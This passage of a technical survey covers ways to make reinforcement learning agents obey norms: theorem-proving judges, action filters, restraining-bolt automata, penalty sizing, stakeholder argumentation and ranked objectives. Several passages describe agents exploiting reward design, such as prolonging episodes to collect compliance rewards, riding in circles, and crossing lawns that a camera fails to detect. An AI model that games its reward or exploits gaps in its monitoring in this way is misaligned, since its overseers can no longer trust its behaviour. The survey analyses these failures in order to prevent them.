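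Neufeld tried two ways of combining the objectives. Linear scalarization adds them as $Q_{task} + w\,Q_N$, with a positive weight $w$. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning caps violation values at a chosen threshold, keeps the actions with the highest capped value, and then picks the one with the highest task value. Violation values are never above zero, so a threshold of zero gives the norms strict priority over the task.

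The size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. If one designer punishes each violation with −1 and another with −50, every policy's violation value is 50 times larger for the second designer. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the same policies are ethical in both cases. Under the strict ranking, the designer therefore doesn't need to tune the penalty, and a delivery robot would take the road however much the parcel was worth. Under linear scalarization, though, the agent still adds points for the task to points for violations, so its choice depends on the product of the weight $w$ and the penalty $p$. A large enough weight exists whenever an ethical policy does, but someone still has to find it, just as they would have had to find a large enough penalty.

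The test used a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost on a 5 × 3 grid, with 9,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under them, eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent, so the ban on eating blue ghosts was implied but never stated. The two multi-objective methods learned the same policy.

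| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With the judge | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| With the judge | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With the judge alone, the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven, so the judge can't replace the filter. The filter alone stopped the violations, but an agent that had learned to rely on eating the ghost then played very badly. Neufeld compares this agent to a driverless car that has to turn back when it reaches the gate of a private road. Training with the judge lets the car choose another route from the start. Using both worked better than using either alone on every measure, except for one ghost eaten by accident because of the power-pellet quirk.

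Larger worlds were harder, and in the full-size maze the agent that ranked norms strictly above its task never left its starting position because it could not violate a norm there. Neufeld also gave the agents permission to eat blue ghosts. The filter applied this permission at once, and the agent using it with an ordinary policy went back to eating blue ghosts while leaving orange ones alone. An agent trained with the judge and linear scalarization kept avoiding both, even though its training had included the permission. It estimated its Q-values from a few features of the maze, including the number of nearby ghosts regardless of colour, and learned the difference only after Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour.

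The judge also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is violated. In the gentle murder puzzle, an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must do so gently. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the duty not to kill rules out both gentle and brutal killing. Both incur the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer the gentle one. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposes violation counting as a supplementary technique that lets agents learn from a wider range of normative systems.

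### Repairing a policy that already exists

An agent trained with the judge has to be retrained when the norms change, while a filter can apply new norms immediately but looks only one action ahead. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, seek an approach between these two. For norms that emerge after training, when learning a new policy could take too long, they compute what they call a policy fix.

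A policy fix is a short emergency plan that replaces the policy's next few actions. Adam and Eiter express the search for one in answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. The planner searches a limited number of steps ahead, gradually extending this horizon, for a sequence of actions that breaks no norm. Among such sequences, it follows the trained policy's preferences among actions. If every sequence breaks some norm, the solver minimises the total penalty for the violations.

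On the private road, such a planner could turn the car around before the gate if the gate were within its planning horizon. A longer horizon catches more problems but takes more computation, and Adam and Eiter developed optimisations to produce fixes under real-time constraints. Planning also requires a description of what each action does, which an agent that learns only Q-values doesn't need. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends teaching norms on the fly to deep reinforcement learning.

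### When stakeholders disagree about a norm

A supervisor, judge or planner can apply only the norms and exceptions that somebody has given it, and the people affected by an agent may disagree about the exceptions. Alcaraz designed the π-NoCCHIO architecture for such disagreements. It keeps Neufeld's two sets of Q-values but replaces the prover with a debate among "avatars", models of stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police.

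Each avatar contains constitutive norms that turn facts into arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. After every action, the judge takes each norm in turn and gathers the arguments that the avatars identify as relevant to it. It accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. If the norm is in the grounded extension and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a reward of −1.

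In Alcaraz's example, a driverless taxi has stopped on a city street beside a nearly empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks this norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi and taxis need to pick people up. The police avatar attacks that argument by pointing to the free parking nearby. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the judge accepts it, rejects the exception for taxis and finds that the taxi has violated the norm. If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the norm's status is still open after that, the judge records no violation.

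The trained taxi then chooses by strict ranking. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi that has to collect a customer standing near a free parking spot, in a zone with a 50 km/h limit:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the two actions with a violation and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Alcaraz also offers a looser version, δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest. With δ = 0.3, the agent chooses an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no violations and a reward of 10. The margin also prevents the agent from discarding a good action because of a small error in its Q-values. However, the margin applies separately to each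 decision, so individually tolerable risks can add up over a journey.

Alcaraz tested both versions in a 10 × 10 grid with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to deliver a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, though the last two norms had exceptions. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking spot, and collecting the second took 5 more points off the score. After two million learning steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. It lost the other two because it couldn't observe exactly when morning would turn into day, which affected whether it could stop on the road.

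In a second version, the taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 points, partly by waiting until evening, when an exception for late passengers lifted the speed limit. Alcaraz counts this as norm avoidance. In a third version, an operator's override sometimes cancelled the exception, and the taxi complied. In a fourth, where a short cut crossed a strip of pavement, the strict taxi kept to the road (the thesis says it kept to the "pavement", evidently a slip). A taxi with δ = 1 took the short cut and earned more, but committed one violation.

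These tests show that an agent can learn norms whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. Alcaraz compared only the two selection rules, so the tests don't show that a debate works better than a prover. The disputes were also small, with at most four arguments about any norm. Larger disputes need not be slow to compute, since finding the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds.

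Once training ends, the taxi needs only its Q-values, so its owner can remove the avatars. This keeps the taxi company's internal rules private and saves computation on the road. But removing them also removes the readable reasons, and after an accident investigators would have to reconnect the avatars to find out which norms had applied. An operator can still switch a norm on or off if the agent trained with that switch, but adding a new norm requires more training.

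### Extracting the exceptions from data

Somebody has to write these arguments and the labels that connect them to what the agent observes. A manufacturer might pay for that work, but an ordinary user probably couldn't do it. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds an argument graph from records of past decisions. The designer must already know the norm, and ARIA looks for the conditions under which people set it aside or reinstate it.

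Each possible argument in the graph is a simple fact about a case, such as "safety = high". One special node, the target, stands for the decision, and the graph predicts that decision whenever the target is in the grounded extension. A second special node can attack the target, so a fact can support the decision by attacking that node. The search starts with the target alone and changes one attack at a time. It ranks graphs first by how few wrong predictions they make on the training data, then by how few attacks they contain.

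On six standard datasets of votes, medical diagnoses, flowers and wines, the basic version of ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy on cases it had not seen. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier that gives no such reasons, averaged 89.5%. The lead comes entirely from one dataset on heart disease, where ARIA scored 79.3% and the classifier 57.8%. On the other five, ARIA trailed by about two points on average, which is a small loss given that it produces a graph people can read.

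None of those datasets concerns norms. The closest test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA predicted the choices in its test cases with 98.4% accuracy. In one dilemma, the car could spare two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. The graph supported sparing the two, and Alcaraz extracted the explanation that the two were crossing legally and that both groups had the same number of children.

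That explanation describes what the respondents chose, which may differ from what a norm permits. If most drivers in a dataset stop on the road when they are in a hurry, ARIA can treat being in a hurry as an exception to the norm. Alcaraz also tested ARIA separately from the taxi, which used handwritten arguments, so we don't know how well an agent would behave if it were trained on arguments ARIA extracted.

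## How can norm violations be turned into penalties that an agent learns from?

A normative supervisor checks each action against the agent's current state, but some duties depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the town requires any delivery robot that drives over a lawn to report the damage before the depot closes. At closing time, a robot in the depot may have reported its damage, failed to report it or never driven over a lawn. Its location and the time are the same in all three cases, so a reward function that uses only those can't penalize only the robot that failed to report. The robot also couldn't learn when to report, because the three cases share one set of Q-values.

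### Automata as memory

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) provides the missing memory. The name comes from Star Wars, where restraining bolts limit what droids do. In the paper, a bolt is a set of formulas, each with a reward, that a designer attaches to an agent with its own task. The formulas use LTL$_f$, a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences, or a more expressive extension of it.

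A program converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them according to the labels true at each step. Some of the states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of these exactly when the steps so far satisfy the formula. The lawn duty needs three states:

| State | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | no report is due | driving over a lawn leads to "owing" |
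| Owing | a report is due | reporting leads to "clear", closing time to "breached" |
| Breached | the deadline passed without a report | nothing |

If the formula describes compliance, "clear" and "owing" are the accepting states, because a report that is still due isn't yet a breach. If the formula describes a violation, only "breached" is accepting.

The bolt adds the automaton's state to the agent's own. "In the depot, clear" and "in the depot, owing" become separate states with separate Q-values, so the robot can learn to report only when it has something to report. With several formulas, the agent's reward for a step becomes

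$$R'(q_1,\dots,q_m,s,a,q'_1,\dots,q'_m,s') = R(s,a,s') + \sum_{i:\; q'_i \in F_i} r_i$$

where $q'_i$ is the new state of automaton $i$, $F_i$ is its set of accepting states and $r_i$ is the reward for formula $i$. Everything in this sum depends on a single step, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can handle it. The price is a larger state space. In the worst case, the size of an automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula, though the lawn duty shows that a useful norm can need very few states.

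The bolt can have sensors that the agent lacks. In one test, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party can locate the tables but can't identify the guests. The bolt identifies the guests and their ages, and tracks what each has received. Its rules are that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. The robot receives only the automaton's state and the rewards from the bolt, yet in a simulated party with two guests it learned to serve them correctly after about a minute. In the video game Breakout, two differently equipped players learned to clear the bricks from left to right using the same bolt.

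De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can find an optimal policy without access to the bolt's sensors. The proof assumes, however, that the hidden features don't otherwise affect what happens next. If the guests' ages changed from party to party, the automaton's state would not reveal that a guest was a minor until the robot had served a beer. A robot can learn to avoid this only if it can observe something that identifies the minor, such as the seat. De Giacomo and colleagues also don't guarantee that a trained agent will comply, since a designer may write a formula that the agent cannot satisfy.

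### Paying for compliance

The formulas in these tests describe tasks to finish, and each episode ended once the agent had satisfied its formula. But an agent satisfies a conditional norm from the first step, before it has done anything. For example, a robot that has never touched a lawn complies with the lawn duty. If the restraining bolt rewards compliance at every step, the robot can collect more reward by making the episode last longer.

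Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, observed this in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to go on collecting rewards. They work through a small version of their merchant game. The merchant starts among bandits and passes a rock and a tree on the way to market. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays $r$ points for every step that doesn't violate it. The merchant has three main options:

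| Policy | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Take only the ore to market | $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9)$ |
| Take the wood as well | $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9) - r\gamma^4$ |
| Stay among the bandits until injury ends the game | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{14}) - 50\gamma^{15}$ |

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the lawful trip beats the unlawful one only if $r$ is above 103.1. It beats staying among the bandits only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no value of $r$ makes the lawful trip the best option. A lower discount factor would help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task.

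This calculation is slightly off because it deducts $r$ for only one step when the merchant takes the wood. An "always" formula stays false once broken, so the merchant should lose the reward for every later step as well. With this correction, $r$ only has to exceed 22.0. But if $r$ is above 21.6, the merchant earns more reward by lingering among the bandits for a few steps before making the lawful trip than by leaving at once. The conclusion therefore still holds, but by a narrow margin.

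Rewarding compliance can work if the designer limits the rewards. In an early example, *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) generated a simulated robot's rewards automatically from declared social norms. Its "Store" norms require a buyer to pick up the goods, pay at the proper place, and do these in that order. A separate mapping, called the grounding, specifies that the robot Robby is the buyer and a battery is the goods. A program then checks Robby's history and classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral.

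In the basic version, Robby earns 1 point for fulfilling all the norms, which ends the episode, and loses 0.0001 points per step to discourage delay. This was enough in a shop with three items, but with 13 items only one of ten training runs succeeded. Almost all runs succeeded once Tomic and colleagues cut Robby's input from 162 numbers to 39 by leaving out most details of objects the norms don't mention. Robby could then buy a drill instead of a battery without retraining, because only the grounding had changed.

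Rewarding each norm separately sped up learning, but it meant that the robot, Robby, could break one norm about the order of events and still collect rewards for the others. Tomic and colleagues prevented this by either stopping further norm rewards after a violation or restarting the episode. Restarting worked slightly better. However, following these norms is Robby's whole task, and it gets no reward for stealing the battery, so the experiments don't test what it would do if stealing were rewarded.

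### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the restraining bolt to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their normative restraining bolt contains formulas that describe violations, each with a penalty. The approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily brings a sanction.

In the small merchant game, this removes the upper limit on the penalty. A single penalty for taking the wood must still exceed 103.1, but any larger penalty works because the merchant now gains nothing by staying among the bandits.

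The violation formulas use F for "eventually" and U for "until". Below, q is the condition that triggers a norm, p is what the norm requires, d is a deadline and e is an exception.

| Norm | Formula | True once |
|---|---|---|
| Plain obligation: p when q | F(q ∧ ¬p) | q holds and p does not |
| Maintenance obligation: after q, keep p true until d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | p fails with the deadline not yet past |
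| Achievement obligation: after q, make p true before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | the deadline arrives with p still undone |
| Permission: p may be left undone if e also holds | F(q ∧ e ∧ ¬p) | the agent uses the exception |

The lawn duty is an achievement obligation, while a rule that an engine must stay off until the robot leaves a loading bay is a maintenance obligation. A permission carries a positive reward that cancels the penalty, so the town can add an exception without rewriting the ban. For example, if the penalty for entering the park is 30 points and robots carrying medicine are permitted to enter, a robot carrying medicine loses 30 points and gets 30 back in the same step.

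Separate penalties also solve the gentle murder puzzle. One penalty applies to any killing and another to a killing that isn't gentle. A gentle killing incurs only the first penalty and a brutal killing incurs both, so the agent has a reason to prefer a gentle killing to a brutal one, and not killing to either. The formulas can refer to the agent's actions as well as to states, so a duty to sound a horn no longer has to be translated into the change the horn is supposed to cause.

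A violation formula that begins with "eventually" stays true forever once the agent has made it true. If the automaton stayed in its accepting state, the agent would receive the penalty at every later step whatever it did, and would have no reason to avoid a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For a plain or achievement obligation, it returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the obligation remains in force and the agent receives another penalty for each further step in violation.

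Because of the reset, a robot that misses the deadline for the lawn duty receives one penalty and has no further obligation, so it has no reason to report the damage late. A town that wants late reports would need to add a second norm, triggered by the missed deadline, with its own penalty.

### The merchant with a bolt

Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms, on a larger map with two dangerous areas.

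| Norms | Points | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | −5 and −120 | It crossed the unavoidable area, gave up its goods there and went around the other |
| Don't take wood, unless carrying none | −100, refunded by +100 | It took wood once |
| Reach the market before sundown | −50 | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

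The first result is the behaviour that no single temporal-logic formula could produce. It depends on the reset, without which the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, and on a setting that forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) reports that without this setting, if the only norm is to stay out of danger, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out.

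In the 2024 tests, the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. Their 2025 method computes the smallest sufficient penalties, which are 2.9 and 67.7 for the first set of norms. The hand-picked values were about 1.7 times as large. The 2024 paper shows one learned path for each set of norms, which establishes that a restraining bolt can produce the right behaviour but not how reliably.

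### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9. A forbidden short cut delivers the parcel on the robot's second step, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The lawful route takes four steps, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The robot breaks the rule on its first step, so the penalty is not discounted and must exceed 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 to make the lawful route more valuable.

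If the bolt detects only half of all breaches, at random, the expected penalty is half the stated one, so the stated penalty must exceed 3.42. Delay also weakens the penalty. If the bolt can't confirm a breach until the twentieth step, as might happen with a deadline, discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, of its stated size. The stated penalty must then exceed about 12.7, even if the bolt detects every breach.

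None of these figures has an upper limit as long as the lawful route exists. If the short cut is the only route, staying at home earns the robot 0 and delivering earns it 9 minus the penalty. The robot therefore breaks the rule and delivers if the penalty is 5, but stays at home, as the merchant did, if the penalty is above 9. Either choice might be right, depending on whether the parcel contains shoes or insulin, but a designer who only wanted the robot to prefer the lawful route may have decided whether it delivers in this case without considering it.

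### Why reward shaping cannot impose a norm

Designers also often add rewards to help an agent learn its task faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

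Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such mistakes. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to every move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A cyclist that rides in a circle gives back on one side what it gained on the other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to conservative fields in physics, where a round trip yields no net energy. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel and only the starting one is left, so for every policy $\pi$

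$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it does not change which action is best.

Because of this guarantee, the method cannot impose a norm that the task reward favours breaking. Suppose a designer tries to keep the robot off the short cut by giving the short cut a potential of −20 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The robot loses 18 points when it enters the short cut, since 0.9 × (−20) = −18. It gains 20 points when it leaves on the next step, which discounting reduces to 18. The two cancel, so the short cut is still worth 9 and the robot still takes it. A more negative potential would increase the loss and the gain equally, so they would still cancel.

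Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. A penalty that enforces a norm must be one of these other kinds, because it is meant to change which policy is best. Shaping can still help an agent learn about a penalty that is already part of its reward. De Giacomo and colleagues used a form of shaping to give their agents part of the reward for a formula early, as the automaton progressed.

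### When the labels are wrong

A bolt can penalise only what its labels record. *Do It for HER* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the function that assigns labels as a black box, which can cause errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. A driverless car's norms may refer to a red light or a crossing pedestrian, but the car has to infer these from imperfect camera and laser scanner data.

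With an automaton, a single error can have lasting effects. If the robot's camera misses the lawn in the morning, the automaton stays in "clear" all day, and the robot receives no penalty at closing time. If the camera mistakes gravel for grass, the robot has to report damage it didn't do.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards as they change state. In its example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one spot, the robot estimates a 60% chance of gold, but the rock is pyrite. If the robot treats gold as certain, the automaton changes state as if gold had been found, and the robot heads for the depot with nothing of value.

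Tracking probabilities seems safer than rounding them, but the obvious method wrongly treats every observation as independent. If a robot digs three times at a spot with a 60% chance of containing gold, this method puts its chance of having gold at 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The chance should stay at 60%, because the robot is digging at the same rock each time. Li and colleagues instead train a model to estimate the automaton's state directly from the agent's whole history, which requires correct rewards only during training.

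Errors that recur in the same situations also undermine the calculation for imperfect detection. Doubling the penalty makes up for a bolt that misses half of all breaches at random. But if the camera misses every lawn in shade, no penalty, however large, protects those lawns, and a robot that saves time by crossing grass can learn to cross them.

Other researchers have agents learn the automaton. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do this from noisy labels, and their agents perform about as well as agents with handmade automata. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) does it from raw observations, without predefined labels. These methods suit tasks in which the environment signals success or failure. In Parac and colleagues' method, for instance, the agent is told whether each run has reached its goal or a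 dead end. To learn a norm this way, the agent would need someone to tell it which runs had broken the norm.

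## What should an agent do when norms conflict with each other or with its task?

A restraining bolt attaches a penalty to each norm. These penalties determine how much of its task the agent sacrifices to obey a norm and, if it can't obey two norms at once, which one it breaks. A program can derive the penalties from a ranking of the norms, or adjust them until violations stay within a set limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

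### Prices, rankings and budgets

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three fixed policies, with these daily averages:

| Policy | Score | Violations | Value if each violation costs $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 4 | $10 - 4w$ |
| Moderate | 6 | 2.5 | $6 - 2.5w$ |
| Lawful | 5 | 0 | $5$ |

The last column is a weighted sum, or linear scalarization. The moderate policy beats the lawful one only if $w$ is below 0.4, and the reckless one only if $w$ is above 2.67. No value of $w$ satisfies both conditions, so the robot never chooses the moderate policy. It switches directly from the reckless policy to the lawful one as the penalty rises past 1.25.

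*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes this problem using two sets of policies, the Pareto front and the convex hull. The Pareto front contains the policies for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective. The convex hull contains the policies that maximise some weighted sum of the objectives. The moderate policy is on the Pareto front, because each of its rivals does worse on one objective, but it is not on the convex hull.

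If the robot chose between the reckless and the lawful policy by coin toss each morning, it would average a score of 7.5 and 2 violations a day, which is better than the moderate policy on both counts. But it would commit four violations on half of the days, and its good conduct on the other days would not help a pedestrian it hit.

Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, puts the norm first and uses the score only to break ties. Under this rule the robot chooses the lawful policy, and would do so even if the moderate one scored 1,000 points with a single violation a year. With a budget of three violations a day, it chooses the moderate policy, because the reckless one exceeds the budget and the lawful one scores less. If the budget applies only to the average, though, the robot can score higher by following the reckless policy three days in four and the lawful one on the fourth. It then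 averages 8.75 points and exactly three violations a day, but exceeds three violations on every reckless day.

### A budget for each episode

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested this difference in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In one dilemma, harmless creatures such as cows are easy food, but a norm forbids killing them. The agent can grow plants instead. Without the norm, it earned 37.1 points per episode and killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes.

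They trained some agents with a fixed weighted sum and others with a budget on the average number of killings. The average budget also works through a penalty, but a program raises the penalty whenever recent violations exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. This is known as a Lagrangian method. A further group of agents had a budget for each episode, built into the quantity they maximised:

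$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $R$ is the game reward for the episode, $v$ the number of violations and $k$ the budget. The factor in front of $R$ falls from about 1 to about 0 when $v$ exceeds $k$. After each step, the agent receives the change in $u$ as its reward. With a budget of one, an agent that has earned 20 points and killed one creature would lose about 21 points by killing another. The agent also sees its running totals, because the right action depends on how much of the budget is left.

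| Training | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted sum looks worst, but part of the gap comes from a lenient weight, since its agent violated the norm nearly twice as often on average as the other two. Comparing the two budgets is fairer, and the difference between them is small here. It was much larger in a dilemma about felling too much wood. At about the same return, the agent with an average budget exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 55% of episodes, against 10% for the agent with a budget per episode. Singh and colleagues used only three training runs per setting, and one run in the wood dilemma collapsed.

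None of this is visible in the averages alone. On a plot of average return against average violations, every method fell along the same curve, and each lost five or six points of return when it complied almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues accept averages where violations offset one another, as with a limit on power consumption.

A constraint can also limit a probability. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. The quickest order may clash with the custom that breakfast comes after the shower. They use the reward to describe the tasks and write the norm as a logical formula with a probability threshold, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard".

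Their algorithm requires the world's transition probabilities. It starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time, computing the probability of satisfying the formula after each action. It discards the actions that fall below the threshold and switches to the most rewarding remaining action if that raises the policy's value. Makarova and Abbas prove that this ends at a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted change can improve. That policy may be far from the best one. In a world with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.0, while the best policy had a value of 78.7. Adding random changes helped, but under the formula about the hazard the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

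The proof also assumes that every change keeps the policy within the constraint, which the printed algorithm doesn't ensure. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the robot gets past its first crossing with probability 0.6. After that, a safe action always succeeds, and a risky one with a higher reward succeeds half the time. The algorithm accepts the risky action because the probability of success from that state is 0.5, but the probability from the start state drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Rechecking the start state after each change would fix this. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work, and if no policy satisfies the formula, their algorithm cannot start.

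### Computing the penalties from a ranking

An agent that ranks its norms and its task by priority can always choose an action, even when it can't satisfy all of them. But ordinary Q-learning needs numerical rewards rather than a ranking. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) computes the smallest weight on an ethical reward that guarantees ethical behaviour. The agent can then learn from a single weighted reward and still end up with the policy that does best at its task among all the ethical ones.

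In the delivery example, the weight must make the lawful policy better than each alternative. It must therefore exceed each alternative's extra score divided by its extra violations, which is 5/4 = 1.25 for the reckless policy and 1/2.5 = 0.4 for the moderate one. A weight above 1.25 satisfies both conditions. Policies off the hull never determine this minimum, so the program only has to find the policies on the hull.

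It does this with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best value the agent can reach from there. The convex hull version stores a set of value vectors for each state, one for every policy that would be best under some weights.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote the ethical reward by hand and later extended their method to several values. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the extension assumes a complete ranking of the values, in which the agent's own achievement never comes first. Designers must therefore choose the ranking themselves before using the method to enforce it.

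*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, applies this to norms written as violation formulas. An ordered normative restraining bolt has a ranking in place of penalties, and a program computes the penalties before training:

1. It treats each norm as a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for every violation.
2. Convex hull value iteration finds the value vectors that would be best under some set of penalties. Each vector has one number per norm and one for the task.
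3. From these, the program takes the vectors with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrows them down by the next norm, and so on. The task comes last.
4. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the smallest penalties that make the chosen vector win.

Written out, the last step is

$$\text{minimise } r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad\text{subject to}\quad \vec w\cdot\vec V^{*} \ge \vec w\cdot\vec V + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other } \vec V$$

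where $\vec V^{*}$ is the chosen vector, $\vec w = (r_1,\dots,r_N,1)$ contains the penalties and a weight of 1 for the task, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin.

Neufeld and colleagues prove two main guarantees. If some policy is best for every norm at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. If the norms conflict, any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties minimises this number for the highest-ranked norm, then for the next norm among the policies that tie on the first, and so on down the ranking.

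Both guarantees apply only to optimal policies, so they don't cover an agent that is still learning or has learned badly. They also concern discounted violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, five violations in a row that begin 20 steps from now count about half as much as one violation now, so the agent would commit all five to avoid that one.

### Why the lower-ranked norm can need the larger penalty

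The 2025 paper tests the method on the merchant who has to cross a forest with bandits. The top norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sundown, and the lower one requires it to stay out of dangerous areas. The two conflict because the merchant can't leave home without crossing a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed that area, avoided a second one where it could have gathered more resources, and arrived on time.

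The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked norm got the larger penalty. A simplified version without discounting shows how this can happen. Let $r_1$ be the penalty for missing the market and $r_2$ the penalty for each dangerous area entered.

| Plan | Points from the task | Dangerous areas entered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
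| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | $-r_1$ |
| Cautious trip | 30 | 1 | $30 - r_2$ |
| Greedy trip | 80 | 2 | $80 - 2r_2$ |

Under the ranking, the merchant should take the cautious trip. This trip scores higher than the greedy trip only if $r_2$ is above 50, because the second dangerous area is worth 50 points to the merchant. It scores higher than staying at home only if $r_1$ is above $r_2 - 30$, which is just over 20 when $r_2$ is just over 50. The top norm needs only a small penalty because the merchant already earns points by going to market. A penalty has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, which has little to do with how important the norm is.

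When norms conflict, a designer can't simply make every penalty large, because how large each penalty can be depends on the others. In the example, if $r_2$ rises to 100 while $r_1$ stays at 21, the merchant remains at home and breaks the higher norm. With a single norm and a lawful way to do the task, any penalty above the minimum works.

Because the agent keeps separate Q-values for each norm, Neufeld and colleagues can switch a norm off by dropping its term from the sum. In one test, the merchant had to leave trees alone, but after 15 steps it was permitted to take one piece of wood. The merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. Some changes to the norms require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the value iteration. The remaining Q-values still reflect outcomes under the old policy, so the agent's new choices may not be best for the new norms.

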